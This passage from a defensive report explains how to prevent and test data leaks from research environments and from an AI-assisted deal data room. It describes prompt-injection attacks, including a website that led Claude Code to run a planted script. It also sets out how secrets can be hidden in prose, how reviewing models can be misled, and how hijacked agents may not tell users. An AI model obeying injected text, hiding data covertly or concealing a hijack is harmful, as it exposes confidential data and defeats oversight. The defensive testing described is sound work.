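Another file held several models and their performance figures in nested layers. One was a support vector machine, a model that separates cases into groups and stores some of its training records to mark the boundary. The researcher had rescaled each measurement *x* with the formula

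*z* = (*x* − mean) / standard deviation

Standardizing the values offered no protection, because the same request included the mean and standard deviation needed to reverse it. If the mean blood pressure is 130 and the standard deviation is 20, a stored value of 1.5 corresponds to a blood pressure of 130 + 1.5 × 20 = 160.

The third file was an HTML report that looked normal in a browser, but its source code contained whole Excel spreadsheets encoded as long strings of letters and digits. Some counts in those spreadsheets were as low as one patient. To show readers how this works, the researchers also hid data on 100 invented patients in a notebook, a file that mixes program code with results. The data is invisible in the usual viewer but appears in a plain text editor.

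Unusually large files prompted a closer look in several cases, but size alone didn't reliably reveal the data in any of the three, and the support vector machine's file was small. Python and R gave no warning either. Software can convert some binary files into readable tables, but only for the code libraries it recognises, and someone has to keep it up to date. Baragilly and colleagues conclude that manual inspection is still essential. Their study shows how scans can miss data, but it didn't measure any scanner's error rate.

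They advise against exporting pickle and other binary files, and prefer simple plain-text tables with the small counts removed. Researchers can turn these into formatted reports outside the environment. Requiring only "plain text" would be too weak, because the HTML report was plain text too. Opening a pickle file can also run code hidden in it, so a checker should open one only on an isolated machine.

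PIONEER staff first consider whether the request is appropriate. If a file would take too much work to check, they can refuse it or help the researcher find a safer format. For an agent, the operator can go further and restrict the export folder to simple tables.

### Releasing a trained model

Some researchers want to release the model itself. Nobody can check a model by reading it, because it may consist of millions of numbers in a binary file. An attacker may be able to work out whether a particular person was in the training data (membership inference) or reconstruct some of the records.

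UK LLC bans taking models out, but *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) points out that other scientists can't reproduce results without the model. Dementias Platform UK assesses each model's risk before considering a release. It can also host a model securely so that outsiders can test it without seeing the data, according to *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment* (Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson, 2025).

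SACRO's developers have a separate set of tools that attack a model before release and report the results. A successful attack is a good reason not to release the model, but a failed one is only weak evidence that release is safe. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that would flag about one of 1,000 training records by chance, so a few real leaks wouldn't stand out. An average result can also hide a high risk to a few unusual patients.

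Brännvall and colleagues want developers to validate these tests on models with known leaks, as laboratories do with measuring instruments. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines, published in July 2026, call for testing but don't explain how to design or validate a test.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that these attacks overstate the danger. It finds that they are unlikely to disclose sensitive information and don't work reliably with reasonable resources on accurate models that haven't overfitted (learned their training data too closely). This could be true for most patients even if a few unusual ones remain exposed. The review covers predictive models and leaves text-generating models to future work.

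Hosting a model is safer than releasing it, because the operator can limit queries and withdraw the model if attacks improve, but nobody can recall a file that others have copied. If a model has to leave, training it with differential privacy limits what even future attacks can reveal, but makes the model less precise. Sometimes a model can be made safer with little loss of accuracy. Smith and colleagues could predict which settings make a tree-based model unnecessarily risky, and found only a weak link between that risk and the model's accuracy.

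### Why prose is harder to check than a table

A table has a fixed number of cells, and software can test each one. A sentence can reveal a price without stating it. Suppose the clean team's draft contains these statements:

- "Northgate pays slightly less than Harlow." Harlow is a public body that publishes its contracts, so the sales manager can look up its price.
- "Northgate has the lowest price in the north." Last week's report gave the range of northern prices as €82 to €97 a unit, so Northgate pays €82.
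- "These 11 northern customers pay the list price." The north has 12 customers, so the missing one must have special terms.

None of these sentences contains a price, and the last doesn't name the customer it exposes. A reviewer can catch them only if they know what the deal team has already read and what it can look up.

AI systems also tend to mention what they have taken out. If counsel tells the assistant to remove Northgate's discount, it may return the corrected report with a note that it has "removed the 14% discount for Northgate". Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Nothing to See Here*, tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 writing tasks in which the user asked for an item and later withdrew it. About half of the finished replies mentioned the edit, and another model that saw only the reply could recover the withdrawn item about 13% of the time.

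Most of these remarks came before or after the document. In ordinary conversations, 57% of full replies mentioned the edit, compared with 5% of the documents inside them. For agents that worked with files, the figures were 50% and 14%. Telling the model that the recipient would see its whole reply helped less, as 36% of replies still mentioned the edit. Counsel should therefore approve the exact file that will be sent, after the last change.

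A secret can also influence what a model writes about. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and asked them to write a story without revealing it. The word never appeared, but a second model shown two stories could pick the one written with that secret up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When told to avoid anything connected with the word, most of the writing models avoided it so heavily that the avoidance became a clue.

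The models leaked nothing in short jokes, and most leaked little in structured essays. A short report with a fixed structure should therefore be safer than free-form commentary, although leaking a word into a story is very different from leaking a price into a legal report. Having a separate session write the summary from approved figures alone would be safer still.

### How much a short text can hide

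Careful reading can't rule out a deliberate code. Suppose an attacker wants all 1,200 customers' prices and is satisfied with 128 price levels. Each price then takes 7 bits, because 2⁷ = 128, and the whole table takes

1,200 × 7 = 8,400 bits = 1,050 bytes

The table is the same size as an ordinary paragraph of about 170 words, so a limit on file size can't stop it from leaving without also stopping paragraphs of that length.

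Data hidden in readable prose looks less suspicious than a block of encoded characters, but it takes more room. If the model can choose between two equally natural wordings once every ten words, each choice carries one bit, and the full table needs 84,000 words. But a text that looks normal to a reader could carry the 12 northern customers' prices (84 bits) in 840 words, or Northgate's price alone in 70.

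### Scans, reviewing models, forms and human readers

Zhang and colleagues also compared ways to stop withdrawn items from reaching the recipient. Their results are the most useful measurements here, although they tested accidental remarks, not deliberate codes.

| Method | Measured result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword and identifier scan that deletes matching sentences | Recoverable items fell from 13.7% to 1.3% in conversations, and from 13.4% to 3.1% for agents | Needs a list of the secrets, and misses new wordings |
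| Second model as reviewer | Matched human labels better than the scan did (0.84 against 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) | Can miss implied facts, and an instruction in the text can mislead it |
| Fixed output form | Recoverable items fell to 0.1% in conversations | 17.8% of requests produced no usable document |
| Human reading | Not measured | Slow, and depends on what the reader knows |

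The scan used a list of the withdrawn items and their alternative names, which a real scan may not have. A clean team can supply a list of customers' names, but searching for prices would produce many false alarms. For example, if Northgate pays €82, a search for that number would also flag a reference to page 82.

The reviewing model was scored on noticing remarks about an edit, which is easier than noticing that a ranking reveals a price. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which a model that judged only the wording of an assistant's answers detected private facts in the assistant's memory 8.2% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 2.4%.

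A reviewing model also reads untrusted text. The draft may quote a contract that contains an instruction to approve the draft, and the reviewing model can follow it, just as an input filter can. The model should therefore have no tools and no ability to release anything. If it can only flag passages for counsel, the worst a hidden instruction can do is suppress a warning. Its comments must stay within the clean team, because a comment explaining why a sentence reveals Northgate's price may itself contain the price.

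The fixed form in these tests was a separate field for the text meant for the recipient, with no restriction on what that text could contain. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, caused 165 of the 214 failures, while three of the six models filled in the field correctly at least 98.5% of the time.

A stricter form would allow no free text. For the lawyer's question about who can cancel, it could list the customers in a fixed order with "yes" or "no" beside each. With 1,200 customers, the list could carry at most 1,200 bits, a seventh of the number needed to encode the price table. The agent could still encode some prices by giving false answers, so counsel should compare a sample of the answers with the contracts.

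Counsel still has to read any prose, because only someone who follows the deal can judge what the sales manager already knows. The scan and the reviewing model can run first, so that counsel doesn't have to look for names that software can find.

### When agents produce more outputs

Human review was slow even before AI agents came into use. SACRO's 2023 statement says that checking one output should take minutes, but that researchers in some facilities could wait ten days because of the volume of requests.

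Suppose an environment receives 60 outputs a day and two people each spend ten minutes checking every one, which takes 20 hours of work in total. If 48 of the outputs are routine tables and software replaces one of the two checkers for those, the work falls to 12 hours. If agents then raise the number of outputs to 300 a day with the same mix, the work rises to 60 hours. This much automation can't keep up with that increase, and tired checkers may start approving files they haven't properly read.

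Green and colleagues point out that promising researchers a later deadline doesn't help, because it only lets the queue grow. They suggest that researchers separate routine results from unusual ones, so that junior staff or software can handle the routine ones and experienced checkers can concentrate on the rest. They also want researchers to choose what to submit instead of sending everything they produce. An agent should therefore have no way to request an export. It can save any number of tables inside the environment, and the researcher can submit the ones that belong in the paper.

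The Czech national health information system avoids reviewing most intermediate work. According to *Implementation of a National Synthetic Data Infrastructure for Privacy-Preserving Analytical Workflows*, researchers develop their queries on artificial records. When a query is ready, authorised staff run it on the real data and review the result, usually removing or merging any group of fewer than ten. An agent could make hundreds of attempts on the artificial records without adding to the reviewers' work. It would also never read real patient records, so it could not hide their contents in a file.

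## Testing the controls and monitoring them in use

Asana, Microsoft and Anthropic each had a control that failed while they believed it was working. The operator of the hypothetical data room can look for such faults before the sale begins by filling the room with invented documents and attacking it. Once the real documents arrive, the operator has to rely on logs and alarms to detect any faults the tests missed.

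### A test plan for the data room

Every test needs false confidential data, so that a leak does no harm. The operator can invent a customer, say Calder Mill, and list its price as €73.19 in the clean-team folder and €73.46 in the price table. The operator can also put a false valuation of 412.7 million in the buyer's draft report. Security engineers call such marked records canaries. If €73.19 appears in an answer to the sales manager, the operator knows that the price leaked from the clean-team folder and not the price table. Rahman and Kim similarly tested with a false token, and they gave the model dummy tools that only recorded its requests, so no data could leave.

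The operator then plants a harmless instruction in each kind of document: a typed contract, a scanned page, a spreadsheet comment, a customer name in the price table and a reply from the seller. The instruction might ask for a nonsense word at the end of the answer. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a similar test with an algebra quiz. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge, but the PDF also contained an invisible sixth problem. The AI assistants Claude and Codex both noticed something odd about the file but still solved the hidden problem.

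The lawyer may also paste a letter into the chat herself, so the test has to cover pasted text too. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a finding by Anthropic that training a model to spot injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey instructions in text a user had pasted.

Getting the model to produce a nonsense word shows that it can be steered, but not that it would disclose a price. Some of the planted instructions should therefore tell the model to send the false valuation to a test account that stands in for the seller.

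Other tests don't need the model. A tester with the sales manager's login sends the tool server every request it should refuse, such as requests to open each of the 60 clean-team documents, read the price column or post an eleventh question in a day. These checks take minutes and give the same result every time, so a single failure proves that a rule is wrong.

Finally, the tester, acting as the sales manager, asks the assistant for facts the sales manager isn't allowed to see. He asks for Calder Mill's price by name, by description and in another language. He repeats a question the lawyer has just asked, to check whether a cache returns her answer. He also asks for two totals that differ only in whether they include Calder Mill.

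| Test | Attacker it imitates | Where to look after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction planted in a document | The seller, or a customer whose letter is in the room | The model, and the tools its session combines |
| Forbidden tool call sent directly | An assistant that has obeyed an injection | The tool server and the database role |
| Question about a forbidden fact | The sales manager | The index, cache, memory and released totals |

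### What to record in each trial

Each trial should record separately whether the model followed the planted instruction, whether a control stopped the action and whether data leaked. If the test plants an instruction to disclose the false valuation and the test seller receives nothing, the model may have ignored the instruction, or it may have followed it and the tool server refused the call. The operator needs to know which happened, because in the second case only one rule prevented a leak.

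| Model followed it | Control stopped it | Data left | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing to stop | No | The model resisted this wording, and the control is still untested |
| Yes | Yes | No | The control worked |
| Yes | No | Yes | The attack succeeded |
| No | No | Yes | The assistant leaked by mistake |

All of this assumes that the model read the planted instruction. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a prompt injection benchmark and found that 39 of its 43 attacks never reached the agent, though the software still counted them as trials. Shaw's own test software does not start if a planted instruction has no valid location or is in a file the task wouldn't make the agent open. In the data room, testers should check the log to confirm that the search returned the planted passage, because otherwise the trial tests the search rather than the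 model.

The audited benchmark also counted an attack as successful if the agent used the tool the attacker wanted for any purpose. The lawyer's ordinary question requires a query to the price table, so an assistant that answered it properly would count as hijacked. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded attack runs by the arguments of each tool call, the success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. One open model had a published attack success rate of 62.8%, but in the corrected test it read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and never followed the instructions in it.

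Searching the output for a marker can produce both false positives and false negatives. In *第二週回顧* (Eric, 2026), a Taiwanese developer's account of 50 test runs on a summarising program, one reply contained the attacker's marker only because the model quoted it while refusing. A search for "73.19" would miss the price if it were written in another form. In one of Rahman and Kim's tests, a filter on outgoing text missed every leak that used an encoding it hadn't been built to reverse. A person should read any message sent from a session after that session opened a canary.

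The operator also has to measure how much useful work the controls prevent. It can run perhaps 50 ordinary tasks, including the lawyer's question about who can cancel, with the controls off and then on, and count how many the assistant completes each time. The run without controls shows how many tasks fail for other reasons. The benchmark Shaw audited counted errors such as missing files as failures caused by its defences.

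Shaw's results for GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, show why security and usefulness should be tested together. Without any defence, one of 43 attacks succeeded. A check that limited the agent to the tools its task needed stopped that attack with little loss of usefulness. A second model that reviewed every tool call stopped no additional attacks, and the share of ordinary tasks that failed rose to 11.5%.

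### How to read the numbers

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Trials without a success | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
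| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A clean result in 300 trials therefore doesn't rule out a rate of 1%, and at that rate an assistant that reads a planted passage 100 times during a deal will probably obey it at least once. (Researchers who use a two-sided interval get slightly higher limits. Rahman and Kim give 2.9% for no successes in 130 trials, where this formula gives 2.3%.)

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the operator runs 300 trials by having the assistant read ten planted documents 30 times each. If each document either always works or never does, the repeats add no information, and the limit is 26%, the same as for ten trials. Three hundred different documents, each read once, would be a much better test.

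Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, ran into this problem. He invited the public to try to extract a secret file by e-mail from his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. None of the more than 6,000 e-mails succeeded, which by the formula would put the success rate below 0.05%. But the assistant at first read the e-mails in batches, and an obvious attack at the start of a batch led it to treat the rest as suspicious. At around the 500th e-mail, it also wrote in its memory that this looked like a security exercise. Irarrázaval then gave each e-mail a fresh context. A data room test should also use a fresh context for each attempt and switch off saved memory.

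Many tests have too few trials to compare two assistants. Shaw calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 60% to 35% would require 62 attack scenarios for each system. Results can also vary between identical runs. Rahman and Kim tested the same model twice with the same settings and counted 51 leaks in 160 trials, then 64. Before crediting a new control with an improvement of that size, the operator should rerun the old configuration.

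### Why fixed attacks give low numbers

The formula covers only attacks like the ones in the test. Anthropic commissioned a test of Auto Mode, a setting in its coding agent Claude Code that replaces permission prompts with an automatic safety check. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, recounts that the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. Even if all 720 runs had been independent, the formula's upper limit on that rate would have been about 0.4%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried his own attack, which worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

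Rehberger used a website to lead the agent through a series of reasonable steps, without telling it to do anything harmful, until it ran its own script in a folder where he had planted a file. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed. A test that checks only whether the agent obeys a planted order would miss this kind of attack, which is another reason to record what the tools did and what data left.

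Testers should therefore revise failed attacks and try again. They should also vary the method, because software rewarded only for success tends to repeat what worked before. AutoPI, the tool that Damianakis and Psounis built, starts from a published list of 132 ways to construct an injection. One model writes an attack of each kind, another judges why it failed, and the first rewrites it. The results include how many kinds of attack worked and how often attacks succeeded.

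Test results can vary widely with the type of attacker used. Damianakis and Psounis cite tests in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker used a single technique that imitates the structure of a conversation. The general attacker evidently hadn't made full use of that technique.

*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes another approach, drawn from an October study of 14 models. It uses adaptive attacks and changes one variable at a time, so that any difference in the result has one explanation. A data room operator could plant the same instruction in a contract and then in a spreadsheet, keeping the model, tools and question the same. Salbego is the founder and CEO of ClawSecure, which sells security for AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in how dangerous agents appear.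 The method is still useful, and an operator can apply it without buying anything.

### What public benchmarks measure

AgentDojo, the set of 97 simulated office tasks used to test CaMeL and FIDES, measures how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack, and how often the attacker's goal is achieved. A program determines whether an attack succeeded by inspecting the simulated mailbox or bank account afterwards. The benchmark's own attacks are fixed templates, and results depend heavily on whether a tester replaces them. Damianakis and Psounis succeeded in more than 70% of scenarios with AutoPI's attacks. Over 90% of the listed techniques worked at least once against the open model Qwen3.6-35B. Claude Haiku 5.5 was more robust, though AutoPI still did better against it than other recent attack software.

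These figures come from tests that favour the attacker, who knows the user's task and sees the result of each attempt. A seller can guess the buyer's questions but would see much less of what the assistant did with them.

IPI Arena, a newer benchmark, came from a public competition that the security firm Gray Swan designed with British and American government institutes and several AI companies. Competitors had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised, you'd never know* reports 8,648 successes in more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, or about 3%, and every model failed some of the time. The results came out in March 2026, so they don't cover the newest models.

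Benchmarks that imitate office work give much higher figures than Gray Swan's 3%. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) tested eight models on 147 scenarios from seven industries, and every leading model failed most of them. Part of the difference is that Gray Swan's figure is a share of attempts, many of them by people who were still learning what worked. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is more relevant to a data room than most benchmarks because it uses long tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and includes data theft among the attacker's goals. Both benchmarks come from companies that sell AI security.

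Some tests save time by replaying a recorded session up to the point where the agent reads the injection. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 85 such replays, each with a goal that the attacker could achieve in one turn. It warns against using the results to compare models, partly because the attack software had trained against Claude models. *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, by Snyk, another security vendor, criticizes tests that grade only the agent's next tool call, because the harmful call may come three steps later. Such a test would miss an injected instruction to save a note in memory for a later session.

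AgentDojo and IPI Arena measure what happens when an outsider plants text for someone else's agent. They don't measure whether a sales manager can get a restricted price by asking for it, whether two permitted totals reveal that price, or whether counsel would notice it in a report. A test that looks for messages to an unfamiliar address would also miss a valuation hidden in an ordinary question to the seller. Ready-made attacks can't fill this gap. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that tamper with an agent's task, notes that each of its cases fits the tools and records of one simulated environment and would need redesigning for a real one. Public benchmarks can help a buyer choose a model, but the buyer needs its own tests to judge the whole system.

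### When to test again

Any change of model, tool or permission can invalidate earlier results, though not every change requires the full set of tests.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Folder permission, user role or database rule | Direct tool calls and questions about forbidden facts |
| New tool, or a new argument for an old one | All of them, because the tool may complete a dangerous combination |
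| New model or new standing instructions | Planted instructions and ordinary tasks |
| Network or sandbox setting | Outbound connections from inside the sandbox |

Some changes happen without any action by the operator. Claude Code's Auto Mode became the default in mid-August 2026, so a company that had tested the earlier default could be relying on a different control. The contract should fix the model version where the supplier allows it. Running a short set of tests every night on a copy of the room with invented documents would catch many unannounced changes.

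### What to log

The natural place for logging is the harness, the software that runs the agent's loop, because every action passes through it. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, guidance from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, recommends logging there and advises companies that deploy agents to keep audit logs for investigating incidents.

| Event | What to record | What it helps establish later |
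|---|---|---|
| Session starts | User, role, model version, and versions of the tools and policy | Which rules applied |
| Search or opened document | The search text, the number and hash of each document and passage, and the user's rights at that moment | What the model had read |
| Tool call | The tool, all its arguments, and the size and hash of the result | What the agent tried to do |
| Refusal or approval | The rule or person responsible, and what that person saw on the screen | Which control acted |
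| Answer or message | The exact text, the recipient and everyone else who could read it | Who may have learned something |

Shaw's test software keeps a similar record, including calls that a control blocked. Without the blocked calls, an agent that tried to leak the valuation ten times and failed would look the same as one that never tried.

The clean team's access rules need to apply to the log, as they do to any other trace, and the log should identify documents by number and hash instead of copying them. The agent's account shouldn't be able to read or alter the log.

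### Which patterns should raise an alarm

Monitoring that companies designed for people may not work for agents, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. A lawyer who opened 100 contracts in ten minutes would be suspicious, while an agent might do that to answer an ordinary question. More useful signs in a data room include:

- a clean-team document number in the results of a search for someone outside the clean team, which should never happen
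- several refused calls in one session, especially if the agent changes the arguments each time
- a question to the seller about something the lawyer hadn't asked about
- one document that keeps appearing in searches on unrelated subjects, which suggests index poisoning
- totals that differ by only one or two customers, counted across all users and their agents
- a connection or name lookup to any destination that isn't on the allowlist.

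Alarms that go off too often stop being useful. Suppose the room has 200 sessions a day and an alarm wrongly flags 1% of them, or about 60 a month. If it also catches one real attack that month, only one alarm in 61 is real, and whoever reads them may well miss it.

A canary gives far fewer false alarms because nobody has a reason to touch it. But during a live sale, a false contract could mislead the buyer, and an invented customer would distort the average price. The operator should remove the test records before the sale begins and keep live canaries only in a folder that no party or assistant has permission to open.

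### Stopping a session

Suppose the tool server blocks three questions in a row from the same session because each is addressed to someone other than the seller. A person may take an hour to respond, so software should carry out the first three steps below without waiting for one.

1. Block the session's ways out, including questions in the queue and drafts that await release.
2. Stop the agent's loop, along with any other agents it has started.
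3. Revoke the session's token at the data room, the database and every tool server. Closing the chat window doesn't do this, and a copied token keeps working until it expires or the servers reject it.
4. Save the log, the session's full input and any notes it wrote, before a routine deletion removes them.
5. Take the documents the session had read from outside parties out of the index until someone has examined them, and set aside any notes or drafts it wrote after reading them.
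6. Replace every password or access key that the session could read.

Tokens that expire after 15 minutes limit the harm if revocation fails. The operator should also rehearse revocation with a test session, then try the old token against each server. A server that still accepts it would leave a hijacked agent connected.

### Working out what was exposed

An investigation has to separate what a session could reach, what it read and what someone else received. For any one session,

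received ⊆ read ⊆ reachable

Suppose a fault in the index let the sales manager's searches return clean-team passages for three days. He could have reached all 60 documents. The log shows that he ran 14 searches, two of which returned restricted passages, one about Northgate and one about Harlow. The saved answers show that the assistant told him Northgate's price but not Harlow's. Counsel can then decide whether he may keep working on the buyer's prices now that he knows one restricted price. Without the saved answers, counsel would have to assume that he knew both prices, and if the operator hadn't logged the searches either, that he had seen all 60 documents.

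If a session may have sent a hidden message, a similar calculation gives the most it could have leaked. Suppose one session wrongly had access to both the buyer's draft and the tool for posting questions, and it posted two questions. At about 14.6 bits each, they can carry at most about 29 bits. That is enough for the valuation but far too little for the price table, which takes 8,400 bits. The buyer should assume the seller may know its valuation.

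The investigators also have to trace copies of restricted data. A restricted price, for example, may be in saved memory, a cache, an e-mail that the sales manager forwarded or the model supplier's logs. For totals, they need to examine all users' queries together, because two people may each have received one of two totals whose difference reveals a restricted figure.

To find the cause of a leak, investigators can rerun the session in a sealed copy of the room, with and without the suspect document. This comparison follows Rahman and Kim's test design, which counts an attack only if the agent leaks after reading the poisoned page but not after reading a clean one. Each version needs several runs because the model's choices vary. Asking the agent what happened is much less reliable, since every model tested in IPI Arena could be hijacked without telling the user.

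### What official guidance agrees on

The Frontier Model Forum agrees with David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that operators should reduce the damage a successful injection can do. The Forum recommends limits outside the model that no text can override, access only to what the task needs, and a person's approval before serious or irreversible actions.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found in its experiments with hijacked agents that shared tests need to keep expanding and that the attacks in them need to adapt, because a system that resists known attacks may fail against new ones. The Frontier Model Forum also asks for better automated attackers.

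OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection is most useful as a checklist of the routes an injection can take. According to Eric, it covers typed input, retrieved text, tool output, images, audio, video and stored context. A data room that contains scanned letters and recorded management calls needs test injections planted in both. Eric cautions that these categories help testers find gaps but don't rank the attacks, since the same wording can succeed in one application and fail in another.

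The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that many agent security problems have no standard benchmark, so an operator can't look up a passing score for them. It also lists as unsolved how to monitor agents without intruding on users' privacy, how to grant and withdraw permissions during a long task, and how to adapt login systems designed for predictable software acting for one user. It recommends human approval but warns that this may create only an illusion of oversight if people click through the approval prompts.

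The operator therefore has to set its own pass marks, which should depend on how much harm a failure would do. Direct tool calls should have no failures, because each failure means a rule is wrong. A research session that cannot send anything out could pass with a model that follows 1% of planted instructions, as long as the lawyer checks its answers against the contracts. The same rate would be far too high for a session that can read the buyer's valuation and write to the seller.
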